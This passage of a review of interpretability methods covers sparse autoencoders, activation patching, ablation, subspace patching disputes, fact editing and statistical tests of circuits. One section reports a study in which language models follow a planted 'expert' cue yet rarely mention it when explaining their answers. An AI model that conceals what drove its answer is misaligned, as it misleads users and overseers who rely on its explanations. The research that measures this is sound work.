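Bricken and colleagues (2023), at the AI company Anthropic, ran a random-network control that favoured SAEs. They trained one SAE on a small one-layer transformer and another on a copy with random weights. The SAE trained on the random copy found many features for single tokens, but the researchers could not make much sense of its other features. They concluded that training creates richer structure than the text alone provides. This suggests that averaging scores, as Heap and colleagues did, may obscure a difference between the kinds of features found in trained and random networks, since a label for a single token is easy to write and score. However, Bricken and colleagues judged the features by reading examples, and a control for larger models should measure how abstract the features are.

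Barez and colleagues note that broad groups of related features are more consistent between training runs than single features are, and Lee and colleagues cite evidence that SAEs trained on different models share some concepts and ways of organising them. One can therefore see dictionaries of different sizes as maps at different scales, which may all be accurate even though none is the only correct one. An auditor can still follow up leads from such a dictionary. But anyone who takes this view gives up the claim that the SAE has found *the* features of the model, so a researcher who says that a model "has a feature for" something should add which SAE it came from and whether it also appears in other runs.

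Some researchers have started to change the model instead. Barez and colleagues describe work by Miller and colleagues (2026), who fine-tune a language model together with its SAE and force the dictionary directions to be nearly at right angles to one another. Each activation then has only one sparse description, so the features are identifiable. However, these features belong to the modified model. The claim that the original model worked the same way is a separate hypothesis, and similar performance on the same tasks would not be enough to confirm it.

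## Ablation and activation patching

Ablation removes everything a component contributes. Activation patching is more selective, because copying in an activation from a well-chosen second input lets a researcher change one piece of information and keep the rest the same.

### One patch, step by step

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes activation patching using the example of a model that completes sentences about landmarks.

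1. Run the model on a clean prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and store its activations. The correct answer is "Paris".
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in", for which the correct answer is "Rome".
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite the activation of one component with the stored one, and let the rest of the run continue as normal.
4. Compare the outputs of the three runs.

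The usual score $s$ is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". Zhang and Nanda rescale it so that 0 means that the patch did nothing and 1 means that it fully restored the clean answer:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{s_{\text{patched}} - s_{\text{corrupted}}}{s_{\text{clean}} - s_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

If the clean score is 4, the corrupted score is −2 and the patched score is 2.5, the recovery is (2.5 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.75. Researchers usually repeat this for every head or layer to find the components with the highest recovery.

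A patch can produce a moderate recovery without restoring anything. If it damages the model until it has no preference between the two cities, the score is 0 and the recovery is (0 + 2) / 6 = 0.33. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn about this kind of false positive and suggest checking the logit of each answer separately. They still prefer the logit difference to probabilities. Adding 2 to an answer's logit can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

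### What a recovery score supports

A recovery of 0.75 supports the claim that this component affects whether the model answers "Paris" or "Rome" on these prompts. It does not show that the component represents the Eiffel Tower or the concept of location. The component may only pass on what earlier layers computed, because its stored activation comes from a run in which those layers processed the clean prompt.

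Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". A neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together and raises the logit of "Prize". If the corrupted prompt consists of random words, restoring the neuron fully recovers "Prize". Restoring the head alone has no effect, because the neuron still doesn't receive "Peace". A researcher who looked only at recovery scores would conclude that the neuron performs the whole task.

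The score also depends on how the two prompts differ. Replacing the Colosseum with the Louvre locates components that deal with the landmark. Translating the sentence into Italian locates those that deal with the language, and changing "in the city of" to "in the country of" locates those that select which fact to recall. A component that makes the model answer with a place name would score about zero in the Eiffel Tower experiment, because it contributes equally to both answers. A score, whether low or high, therefore shows little about what the component does in general.

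Researchers can also patch in the opposite direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one, and see which replacements break the answer. The two directions can give different results. Suppose components A and B both feed into C, which determines the output:

| How C works | Components that restore the answer | Components that break the answer |
|---|---|---|
| C needs both A and B | C | A, B and C |
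| C needs only one of A and B | A, B and C | C |

Restoring a component's activation tests whether the component is sufficient to bring the behaviour back, and breaking the component tests whether the behaviour needs it. With a hypothesis such as "this head is important for recalling cities", it is unclear which test the head would have to fail to count as evidence against it.

### Choosing the replacement

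A researcher who ablates a component has to choose what to replace its output with. Suppose a head outputs 10 for men's names and 12 for women's, with an average of 11, and later layers work properly only if they receive a number close to 11. Setting the output to zero changes it by 10 or 12. Setting it to the average changes it by 1, and copying the output from a prompt with a name of the other gender changes it by 2.

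Replacing the head's output with zero tests whether the model relies on any part of that output, including the part that stays constant across inputs. Replacing it with the average tests whether the model relies on what varies between inputs, and replacing it with the copied output tests whether the model relies on the information about gender. A researcher who zeroed the head could therefore see the model's performance collapse and wrongly conclude that the model relies on the head's information about gender.

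Zero may also be a value that the head never produces. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) notes that different projects have used zeros, averages and activations from other inputs as replacements. It cites Chan and colleagues (2022), who argue that both zeros and averages take the model too far from activations that can occur. If so, some of the damage comes from giving later layers strange input, and is weak evidence of what the component normally does.

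Zhang and Nanda found that the same concern applies to corrupted prompts. Meng and colleagues (2022) corrupted the subject of a sentence by adding random noise to its token vectors, and concluded that models recall facts mainly in their early and middle MLP layers. Zhang and Nanda repeated this kind of experiment in GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of prompts. With noise, the recovery scores had a clear peak around layer 16. This peak was two to five times as high as when they swapped the subject for another real one, depending on how many layers they restored together.

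Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal mechanisms. In a smaller model, one early head normally helps detect that a name occurs twice. With noisy inputs, this head's usual attention pattern largely disappeared, and on two of their three measures the head appeared to clearly harm the model's performance. They call this evidence tentative. Noise also did not exaggerate every result, since real replacements gave a sharper peak than noise on some arithmetic tasks. Still, the claim about where a model recalls facts depended partly on how the researcher corrupted the prompt, even though it should not have.

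### When other components compensate

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that ablating one attention layer of a language model led another layer to compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so might teach it to cope with missing parts.

Heimersheim and Nanda put the compensation in that study at about 70%. If a head normally adds 2 to the logit difference and later components make up 70% of the loss, removing the head lowers the difference by only 0.6. The effect is usually still visible, but a researcher who had predicted a fall of at least 1 would reject a correct hypothesis about what the head contributes. Also measuring the head's direct contribution to the logits would reveal the discrepancy.

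Compensation also makes it harder to say that a model needs a given head. Nam, Conklin and colleagues (*Causal Head Gating*, 2025) gave every attention head in four Llama models an adjustable gate between 0 (off) and 1 (fully on). They trained the gates, but not the model, to keep the model's answers accurate. They did this twice, once with a slight pressure to open the gates and once with a slight pressure to close them. They counted a head as helping with the task if it stayed on despite the pressure to close.

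They repeated this ten times from different random starting points. On syntax tests, only 0.7% to 1.5% of heads, depending on the model, helped in all ten runs, but around 70% helped in at least one. The models seem to contain several largely separate sets of heads that can each do the task. On mathematics tests, by contrast, 18% to 38% of heads helped in every run. For most heads in the syntax tests, the hypothesis "the model needs this head" is therefore incomplete, because the effect of removing the head depends on which other heads are on.

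### Comparing the damage with random removal

Removing many attention heads harms almost any model, so a fall in accuracy means little without a comparison. In *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) tested 17 language models on completing abstract patterns, such as AAABAAA followed by B. They ranked attention heads by how closely their outputs resembled brain activity recorded from people doing the same task, and separately by a patching score. They then removed heads in order of each ranking and compared the results with removing the same number of random heads.

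| Heads removed | Largest loss of accuracy beyond random removal | Share of heads removed at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Highest patching scores | 42.6 points | 12.5% |
| Most similar to brain activity | 12.8 points | 24.5% |

The patching scores, obtained by restoring single heads in corrupted prompts, thus correctly predicted that removing certain heads together would be especially harmful. Similarity to the brain was a much weaker predictor.

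Many of the brain-like heads attended to the symbol that occurs only once, such as the B in AAABAAA. In Llama-3.1-70B, removing the 800 heads that best fitted this description lowered accuracy from 71.5% to 63.5%. Removing 800 random heads typically lowered it to below 50%, so the selected heads mattered less than most. Without this comparison, the smaller fall might have suggested that the model solves the task partly by looking for the odd one out.

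Another group of heads attended to repeated symbols, and removing them hurt performance more than removing random heads did. One hypothesis was that these heads help build a representation of the pattern that later heads use, in which case removing them should damage that representation. When Pinier and colleagues removed 130 of these heads from Llama-3.1-70B, accuracy fell by 5.5 points, but a classifier could still identify the pattern from the later heads' outputs with 100% accuracy. The predicted drop in accuracy therefore occurred, but the predicted damage to the representation did not.

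### The dispute over patching a direction

Replacing a whole component is a crude intervention if the relevant information lies along a single direction in its activations. Researchers can instead replace only the part of the activation that lies along that direction. If $v$ is a direction of length one, $h$ is the current activation and $h'$ is the stored one, the result is

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + (v \cdot h' - v \cdot h)\,v$$

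To find a suitable direction $v$, researchers often use distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains $v$ until the patch changes the output as intended. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a patch can succeed even if the network does not normally use that direction.

Their simplest example is a network that takes a number $x$ and outputs the same number. It has three neurons with activations $(x, 0, x)$, and its output is

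$$y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3$$

Only the third neuron carries the input's effect to the output. The first varies with the input but is not connected to the output, and the second is connected to the output but is always zero.

Suppose the input is 1 and the researcher patches from a run with input 5. Patching the third neuron gives the correct output of 5. If the researcher instead patches the direction halfway between the first two neurons, $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, the activations change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch transferred information about the input from the first neuron, which is disconnected from the output, to the second, which is normally dormant but can affect the output. A researcher who saw only the outputs might conclude that the network stores the number in the first two neurons.

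Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went shopping, and John handed a drink to" with "Mary", the name that occurs once. According to an earlier study of this task, some attention heads signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and later heads use this signal to find the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between the two groups but seemed to contribute very little.

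They used DAS to find a direction for name order in this MLP and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They tested both on sentences with names and wording not used in training. In the table, a reduction of 100% means that the average preference for the correct name has disappeared, and a higher figure means that the average preference has shifted to the wrong name.

| What they patched | Reduction in preference for the correct name | Answers changed to the wrong name |
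|---|---|---|
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

If the MLP normally transmitted the order of the names, patching all of it should also have reduced the model's preference for the correct name. Instead, the model became slightly more confident in that name. When Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the single direction that cannot reach the output, most of the direction's effect also vanished. The direction in the residual stream passed both checks.

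They also replaced the MLP's weights with random ones and could still find a direction in its activations with an even stronger effect on the answer. Random weights cannot contain anything the model learned about names, so an effect of this size is not enough to show that the original MLP stores such information. Such directions are probably common, because the MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream with only 768 dimensions, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its activation space are disconnected from its output.

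In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, reject the word "illusion". They judge an explanation by how well researchers can use it to predict and control the network's behaviour. If a patch along some direction lets researchers do this reliably, they regard it as a discovery about how the network works, even if part of the direction is disconnected. Activations naturally vary in directions that later layers ignore, so a good direction may include some of that variation.

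They support this with the three-neuron network, where even the third neuron, which everyone agrees is responsible for the output, has a disconnected part. When Wu and colleagues removed that part and patched only the remainder, the output was 1.8 instead of 5, so the check seems to reject a good direction. They got this result because they left the remainder shorter than length one. Rescaling it to length one, as the patching formula requires, gives an output of 5, and the third neuron passes. But the misleading direction then passes as well, because its connected part points the same way. In this network, the check does not distinguish the two directions under either calculation.

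Wu and colleagues also dispute the evidence from GPT-2. The MLP direction changed only about 4% of answers, which they count as a failure to find anything. In their own replication, the best direction in the residual stream changed about 70%. They add that a model's preference for the correct name can weaken without changing its behaviour. If only two names are possible and the probability of the correct one falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the preference has halved, but the model still gives the same answer. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, and argue that several components often contribute to one signal, so a component that accounts for half of the preference is important even if it cannot change the answer alone.

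In a separate experiment on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues found MLP directions that changed the model's answers, for example from "Paris" to "Rome" when asked where the Eiffel Tower is. Wu and colleagues object that each direction was trained and tested on the same pair of facts. A direction that only makes the model output the answer from the other prompt would pass this test without revealing anything about how the model stores facts.

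The two groups agree more than their papers' titles suggest. Both found the order of the names in the residual stream after layer 8, and neither believes that the layer-8 MLP supplies it. They disagree about what a successful patch establishes. One hypothesis is that patching this direction will change the answer. This is a prediction about a modified network, and a dormant pathway can make it true. Another hypothesis is that the unmodified network uses this direction when it answers. If so, patching the whole component should have a similar effect, but it did not for the MLP. The first hypothesis may be enough for someone who only wants to steer a model.

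### Locating a fact and editing it

If patching shows where a model stores a fact, that should also be the best place to change it. Meng and colleagues relied on this idea when they developed ROME, which edits the weights of one MLP layer so that the model gives a new answer. They used causal tracing, their version of patching with noise, to help choose the layer. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested the idea on individual facts.

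Hase et al. (2023) used GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, and 652 facts that it completed correctly. For each fact, they measured how much of the correct answer's probability returned when they restored the activations around a given layer. Then they used the editing method ROME to make the model give a false answer and recorded how far the probability of that answer rose, as a share of the largest possible rise. If tracing shows where a fact is stored, edits should work best at the layers it identifies.

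Tracing scores did not predict how well edits would succeed. At layer 6, the standard choice for ROME, the correlation between the tracing score and edit success was −0.13, and in most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing score raised this only to 94.8%.

ROME's average score was above 96% in every layer that Hase and colleagues tested except the last, so there may have been little variation left for causal tracing to explain. They also tested other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these experiments, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, which left much for tracing to explain, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. The largest gain came when they trained the model to give the correct answer despite a noisy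 subject, the task that most resembles causal tracing.

Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing shows where activations carry information about a fact, while editing shows where changing the weights can alter the answer. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact, and that an edit in one layer can override what others contribute. Makelov and colleagues offer a more specific explanation. They show that a ROME edit is roughly equivalent to an intervention on a single direction, so it may also work through a dormant pathway in a layer that does not store the fact.

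The failed prediction refutes the assumption, made in many earlier studies, that a successful edit confirms the location. It does not refute the tracing results themselves, since restoring the activations did bring back the answer. Hase and colleagues tested only short English prompts and two models, neither larger than GPT-J, so the relationship might differ in larger models or for other kinds of knowledge.

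### A direction fitted to scrambled labels

Even when a direction clearly affects the output, the effect may not come from the information the researcher named it after. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, built a set of controls for this problem to test whether a language model, when it explains its answer, uses what caused that answer.

Each prompt contained a multiple-choice question and a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular option, which was always wrong. This cue made three models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. When Eftekharizadeh asked the models why they had chosen it, they mentioned the expert only 0.4%, 1.8% and 6.4% of the time. The models might still have used the cue while producing the explanation, but only an experiment on their activations could show whether they did.

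In one experiment, the prompt included a cue: an expert naming one of the answer options. Copying activations from the run in which the model chose its answer into the run in which it explained the answer changed the measured output by 0.194. Copying activations from a prompt in which the expert named a different option changed it by 0.189. Almost all of the effect therefore came from inserting activations from another run, whichever option the expert had named, so the first number alone is not good evidence that the explanation draws on the cue.

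In the main experiment, Eftekharizadeh looked for a direction that encodes which option the expert had named. In Llama-3.2-3B, the fitted directions accounted for about 95% of the relevant variation in activations on new questions ($R^2 = 0.95$). Eftekharizadeh then erased the direction and measured how far the model's next-token probabilities at the start of the explanation moved towards those it would give if the expert had named the other option. They moved by 0.28% of the effect of actually changing the cue. This shift was tiny but statistically clear, and larger than the effect of random directions with the same statistical spread as the model's activations.

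The stricter control repeated the entire fitting procedure with scrambled labels. For each training question, Eftekharizadeh randomly reassigned the letters of the options, so the fitted direction could no longer encode which one the expert had named. Erasing this direction reproduced 61% to 76% of the original effect. Under a rule fixed in advance, the control had to reproduce clearly less than half, so the result failed. The two edits were about the same size, so a larger edit cannot explain the control's effect. Scrambling also changes which pairs of options the training data compare, so the control differs from the original in more than the labels' meaning.

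Eftekharizadeh applied the same rules to all the models. The effects in the table are percentages of the effect of changing the cue.

| Model | Erasing the direction | Replacing the value along it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.00% | −0.02% | No measurable effect |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.01% | Negligible effect |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.28% | 0.00% | Scrambled labels reproduced most of the effect |
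| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.06% | 0.05% | Replacement passed, erasure did not |

Eftekharizadeh tested Llama-3.2-1B after the other models, and it passed on one of the two interventions. Replacing the value along the direction with the one from the other cue had a larger effect than both controls every time. But these edits were roughly 3 times as large as those with scrambled labels and 12 times as large as those along random directions, so their size may explain the larger effect. Erasing the direction, where the edits were of similar size, had no clear effect. Eftekharizadeh reports this problem alongside the pass and did not change the rule for passing afterwards.

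The design also changes two things at once. When the expert's choice changes, the answer under discussion stays the same, so the cue switches from agreeing with that answer to contradicting it. A real effect could reflect either change.

Eftekharizadeh holds that a failed control shows only that use of the cue is "not established". The explanation could still draw on the cue through other components, or through an encoding that a single direction misses. This limit is reasonable, but it means that no experiment of this kind can refute the general claim that a model uses the cause of its answer when explaining it. The experiment can still count against more specific claims, such as the claim that erasing this direction in Llama-3.2-3B has at least 1% of the effect of changing the cue, because the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is 0.35%.

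### Stating the assumptions

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that interpretability papers often treat a good score as proof of a cause. A score measures what changed after an intervention. To conclude that a particular mechanism was responsible, researchers need further assumptions, called identification assumptions. Lin and Liu list three for activation patching: the chosen components include every causal route to the behaviour, the patch does not activate a dormant route, and the score measures the behaviour of interest. The directions Makelov and colleagues found in the MLP violate the second assumption but still produce a substantial score.

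Lin and Liu want every paper that makes a causal claim to list its assumptions in a separate section, test at least one of them, and explain how the conclusion would change if it were false. None of the ten interpretability papers they examined had such a section. Six discussed some of their assumptions, and four stated none. Five used a score as support for a causal claim without separating it from the assumptions, and three more did so in part.

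These figures are weak evidence about the field as a whole. Lin and Liu picked the ten papers by hand, and one person coded them. They then had two people code 30 papers, and these coders also found no section dedicated to assumptions. But they saw only titles, abstracts and details such as the venue and year. An abstract would rarely reveal whether a paper has such a section, so the second audit could easily have missed one.

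The coders also disagreed on important points. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.26 for whether a paper disclosed its assumptions and 0.43 for whether it used a score in their place. Lin and Liu counted 19 or 26 of the 30 papers as using a score this way, depending on how they resolved the disagreements. They acknowledge that the exact counts are unreliable.

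Researchers have a reason to state their assumptions regardless of these counts, because a stated assumption can suggest a test. For example, a researcher who states the assumption that a patch does not activate a dormant route has a reason to patch the whole component, which takes one more run of the model per prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends combining patching with ablation, new sets of prompts and control patches of unrelated activations.

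## Circuits as hypotheses

A patching score usually concerns one component, while a circuit diagram represents a broader hypothesis, that a small set of components and connections carries out a task and the rest of the network hardly matters for it. Researchers have more ways to disprove this broader hypothesis. They can switch off everything outside the circuit and see whether the behaviour survives, or switch off parts of the circuit and see whether the behaviour breaks.

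### How GPT-2 Small finds the right name

The most studied circuit in a language model completes sentences like the one about Mary and John that Makelov and colleagues used. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) examined how GPT-2 Small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object. Across 100,000 such sentences, the correct name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the other name's, and it was the higher of the two 99.3% of the time.

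Wang and colleagues propose that the model finds all the names, discards any that occur twice, and outputs the one that is left. They looked for the responsible attention heads by working backwards from the logits. For this they used path patching, a form of activation patching that changes a head's output only along chosen routes, so that a researcher can see which later heads it affects directly. They found 26 heads, which they sorted into seven groups:

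| Group | What the heads do in the example |
|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | At the second "John", they attend to the first one and signal that the name has occurred before. |
| Previous token heads and induction heads | Together they produce the same signal by another route. |
| S-inhibition heads | At the last word, they pass on this signal, which steers the name movers away from "John" (S stands for subject). |
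| Name mover heads | They attend to "Mary" and raise its logit. |
| Negative name mover heads | They lower the logit of the name they attend to. |
| Backup name mover heads | They take over if the name movers are switched off. |

Each of these descriptions is itself a hypothesis, and some have better support than others. If the name movers copy names, they should do so for any name. Wang and colleagues calculated what each of the three name movers would output if it attended entirely to a given name. In over 95% of cases, that name was among the five tokens the output promoted most, compared with less than 20% for an average head. There is less evidence about the duplicate token heads. It includes their attention patterns on random tokens, but Wang and colleagues left out further checks for lack of time.

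The account also covers only attention. Wang and colleagues left every MLP running in all their experiments, and the model cannot do the task without the MLPs after the first layer. The claim is therefore that these 26 heads account for attention's contribution to the task, while relying on MLPs whose role nobody had examined in detail.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output on similar sentences containing three different names. This removes information about which name occurs twice but keeps the grammar. Let $F(M)$ be the average logit difference for the full model $M$, and $F(C)$ the average when only the circuit $C$ works normally.

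A circuit $C$ is faithful to a model $M$ if $|F(M) - F(C)|$ is small, where $F$ measures the preference for the correct name. Here the gap was 0.46, which is 13% of the full model's score of 3.56, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's preference.

A faithful circuit can still be incomplete. Suppose a network contains two copies of a mechanism and needs only one. A circuit containing either copy alone is perfectly faithful, but it omits the other copy, which the network also uses. GPT-2 Small has similar redundancy. When Wang and colleagues switched off all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because the backup heads took over.

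They therefore also require completeness. For every subset $K$ of the circuit, removing $K$ should affect the circuit and the full model alike, so this gap should be small:

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

In the example with two copies, suppose the circuit is the first copy. Removing all of it leaves nothing of the circuit, but the full network still works because the second copy remains. The gap is therefore large, and the circuit fails the test.

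Minimality requires that the circuit contain no idle parts. For each head $v$ there should be some set $K$ such that removing $v$ makes a clear difference once $K$ is gone:

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

The 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to check them all. Wang and colleagues found small gaps when they tried random subsets and whole groups of heads. They then searched for the worst case by building up $K$ one step at a time, and found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's normal logit difference. The circuit therefore fails completeness as they define it. The sets that revealed the failure mixed heads from several groups and usually had no obvious interpretation. Every head passed the minimality test, but some barely passed, with an effect of about 1% of the normal logit difference.

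Faithfulness alone is a poor guide to whether a circuit is complete. Wang and colleagues tested a simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than the larger circuit's 0.46. But tests with random subsets quickly showed that it was incomplete, because it lacked the heads that take over in the full model. Under the worst-case search, the two circuits did about equally badly.

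If the model relies on spotting repeated names, as in the three-step account, it should make more mistakes when "Mary" occurs twice as well as "John". Wang and colleagues inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day" before the last clause, and the model preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence repeated "John" instead, the figure was 0.4%, so adding a sentence did not by itself cause the increase.

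This is good evidence that the model uses repetition, though Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of such sentences without knowing about the circuit. The three-step algorithm also does not fully explain the result, because it has no name left to output when both names are repeated, yet the model still preferred "Mary" more than three quarters of the time.

### Six circuits and three statistical tests

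Wang and colleagues measured how far their circuit departs from the ideal, but they did not say how large a departure would refute it. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) turned similar criteria into statistical tests. They treat a circuit as a set of edges, the connections between components, and remove an edge by feeding the receiving component a value from a corrupted prompt.

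- **Equivalence.** On a random input, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to get the higher score on the task. Shi and colleagues allow the circuit to win between 40% and 60% of the time.
- **Independence.** Once the circuit is gone, the rest of the network should know nothing about the task, so its scores should be statistically independent of the full model's.
- **Minimality.** Every edge should matter. To find out how much a useless edge matters, Shi and colleagues add a random path to the circuit, remove one of the new edges and record the change in the score. They repeat this at least 1,000 times. Removing a real edge of the circuit should make more difference than removing most of these random ones.

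They applied the tests to six published circuits. Two come from tiny transformers made with Tracr, which compiles a written program into a network's weights, so the correct circuit is known. The other four are from trained transformers.

| Circuit | Task | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr, reversal | Reverse a sequence | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Tracr, proportion | Compute the share of tokens that are "x" | Pass | Pass | Pass |
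| Induction | Continue a repeated sequence | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Predict the next variable name in the documentation of a Python function | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | Choose "Mary" over "John" | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Complete "from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The built-in circuits show that a circuit can meet the ideal. Of the others, the induction and docstring circuits come from small experimental transformers, while the two circuits that failed every test come from GPT-2 Small.

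The failures are stronger evidence than the passes. A circuit passes if the data do not contradict the ideal, which can also happen because a test is too weak to detect a problem. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests of equivalence and independence miss a bad circuit. However, the equivalence test can also fail a circuit that closely matches the model, because it counts only which of the two has the larger logit difference on each sentence, not the size of the gap. If the circuit's logit difference were 3.4 on every sentence and the model's were 3.5, the circuit would fail, although the two behave almost identically.

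A circuit can fall short of the ideal and still be far from arbitrary. Shi and colleagues compared each circuit from a trained transformer with 100 random subnetworks at each of several sizes. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random subnetworks that kept 90% of the model's edges, and the induction and docstring circuits were more faithful than those that kept 30%. Removing any of the four circuits also did more damage than removing an equally large random set of edges from outside it.

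Some edges in these circuits are unnecessary. Shi and colleagues removed edges starting with the least important, and could take out about 20% of the indirect-object circuit and about 50% of the greater-than circuit with little loss of faithfulness. The hypothesis that GPT-2 Small needs exactly these edges is therefore false, but a serious attempt to refute the weaker hypothesis, that they contribute far more to the task than random edges do, has failed.

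Shi and colleagues found that, for the indirect-object and greater-than tasks, removing the whole model did less damage than removing the circuit alone. This is hard to reconcile with any simple explanation. It happened only when the replacement values came from corrupted prompts, not when they were zeros.

### Scores that depend on the method of removal

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) compared seven published studies and found that no two removed components in the same way. They then remeasured the faithfulness of the indirect-object circuit with different methods. Wang and colleagues had obtained the figure of 87% by replacing the outputs of whole heads with averages. Removing individual connections instead gave much higher scores. In the version closest to the circuit as Wang and colleagues had drawn it, the median was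 well above 100%, meaning that the circuit gave the correct name a larger advantage than the full model does. Using activations from another sentence instead of averages lowered the scores, and so did ablating at every token position.

Even the order of the arithmetic matters. Suppose there are two sentences:

| | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit as a share of the model |
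|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence A | 4.0 | 3.4 | 85% |
| Sentence B | 0.1 | 0.6 | 600% |

The circuit recovers 4.0 / 4.1, or 98%, if a researcher averages the logit differences before dividing, but 343% if the researcher divides before averaging. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues found that dividing first gave substantially higher scores for the same circuit.

Scores also varied widely between sentences, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues took this as a sign that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) tested whether the spread arises because one circuit has to serve many sentences, by looking for a separate circuit for each one. The scores still varied enormously. The worst occurred where the model itself barely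 distinguished the two answers, because calculating the score then means dividing by a number close to zero. In the table above, the circuit is off by 0.6 on sentence A and by 0.5 on sentence B, but only sentence B gets a very bad score. Extreme percentages on single sentences are therefore weak evidence against a circuit.

Under this explanation, the circuit still depends on the ablation method, which Miller and colleagues consider part of the hypothesis. If the researcher replaces the missing parts with zeros, the circuit also has to include the heads that signal that a name should come next, whereas with averages it only has to select the correct name. The claim "this circuit performs the task" becomes definite once the researcher specifies what replaces the missing parts.

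### Different data, different circuits

Researchers now mostly find circuits with algorithms. A typical algorithm estimates how much patching each edge would change the output, averages this over a set of prompts and keeps the edges with the largest effects. If the resulting circuit describes the model, the algorithm should find a similar circuit when given similar prompts.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, checked this in GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama with 1 billion parameters. They measured how similar two circuits are with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of edges in both circuits by the number in at least one:

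$$J = \frac{|E_1 \cap E_2|}{|E_1 \cup E_2|}$$

Two 100-edge circuits with 72 edges in common score 72/128, or 0.56, because they have 128 distinct edges between them. Méloux and colleagues changed the prompts in several ways, including bootstrapping, which draws a new dataset at random from the old one, so that some prompts occur several times and others not at all. They also recorded how often a circuit's answer differed from the full model's.

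| Change to the prompts | Average Jaccard index | Answers that differ from the model's |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrapping | 0.561 | 44% |
| New prompts of the same kind | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrases | 0.799 | 15% |

Reshuffling the same prompts changed the circuits more than rewording them did. The rows are not fully comparable, because Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the prompts for one of their three tasks, subject–verb agreement. The last column shows that many of these circuits imitated the model poorly, and the instability of a poor circuit is little evidence of how stable a good one would be.

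Part of the instability comes from the model. In GPT-2 Small, the exact effect of patching an edge typically varied between prompts by about half its average. A common fast approximation varied even more, often by more than its average. The algorithm must include or exclude each edge, so a small change in an estimate can change the diagram.

The algorithm's settings can matter even more. On the greater-than task in one Llama model, two combinations of settings produced circuits of 10 and 28 edges that shared only three edges (a Jaccard index of 0.086). The circuits' answers differed from the model's about equally often, 20% and 19% of the time, and someone who saw only one circuit would have no reason to suspect that the other existed.

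Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that a circuit should count as stable only if its average Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrapped datasets. They do not claim that unstable circuits prove a lack of identifiability, since better estimates might remove some of the noise. The index also gives trivial and central edges equal weight, so a circuit with a low score could still have a stable core.

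Wu, Tonin and Cevher showed that some of the noise is avoidable. Their improved way of scoring edges made circuits at least as stable across new samples of prompts, and often more stable. But circuits also depended on the prompts' wording. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 Small, they found a circuit for each prompt, and the prompts fell into two groups according to their sentence template. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between the groups. In one case, a circuit that promotes plural verbs in one sentence made the model favour singular verbs when they patched it in on another sentence.

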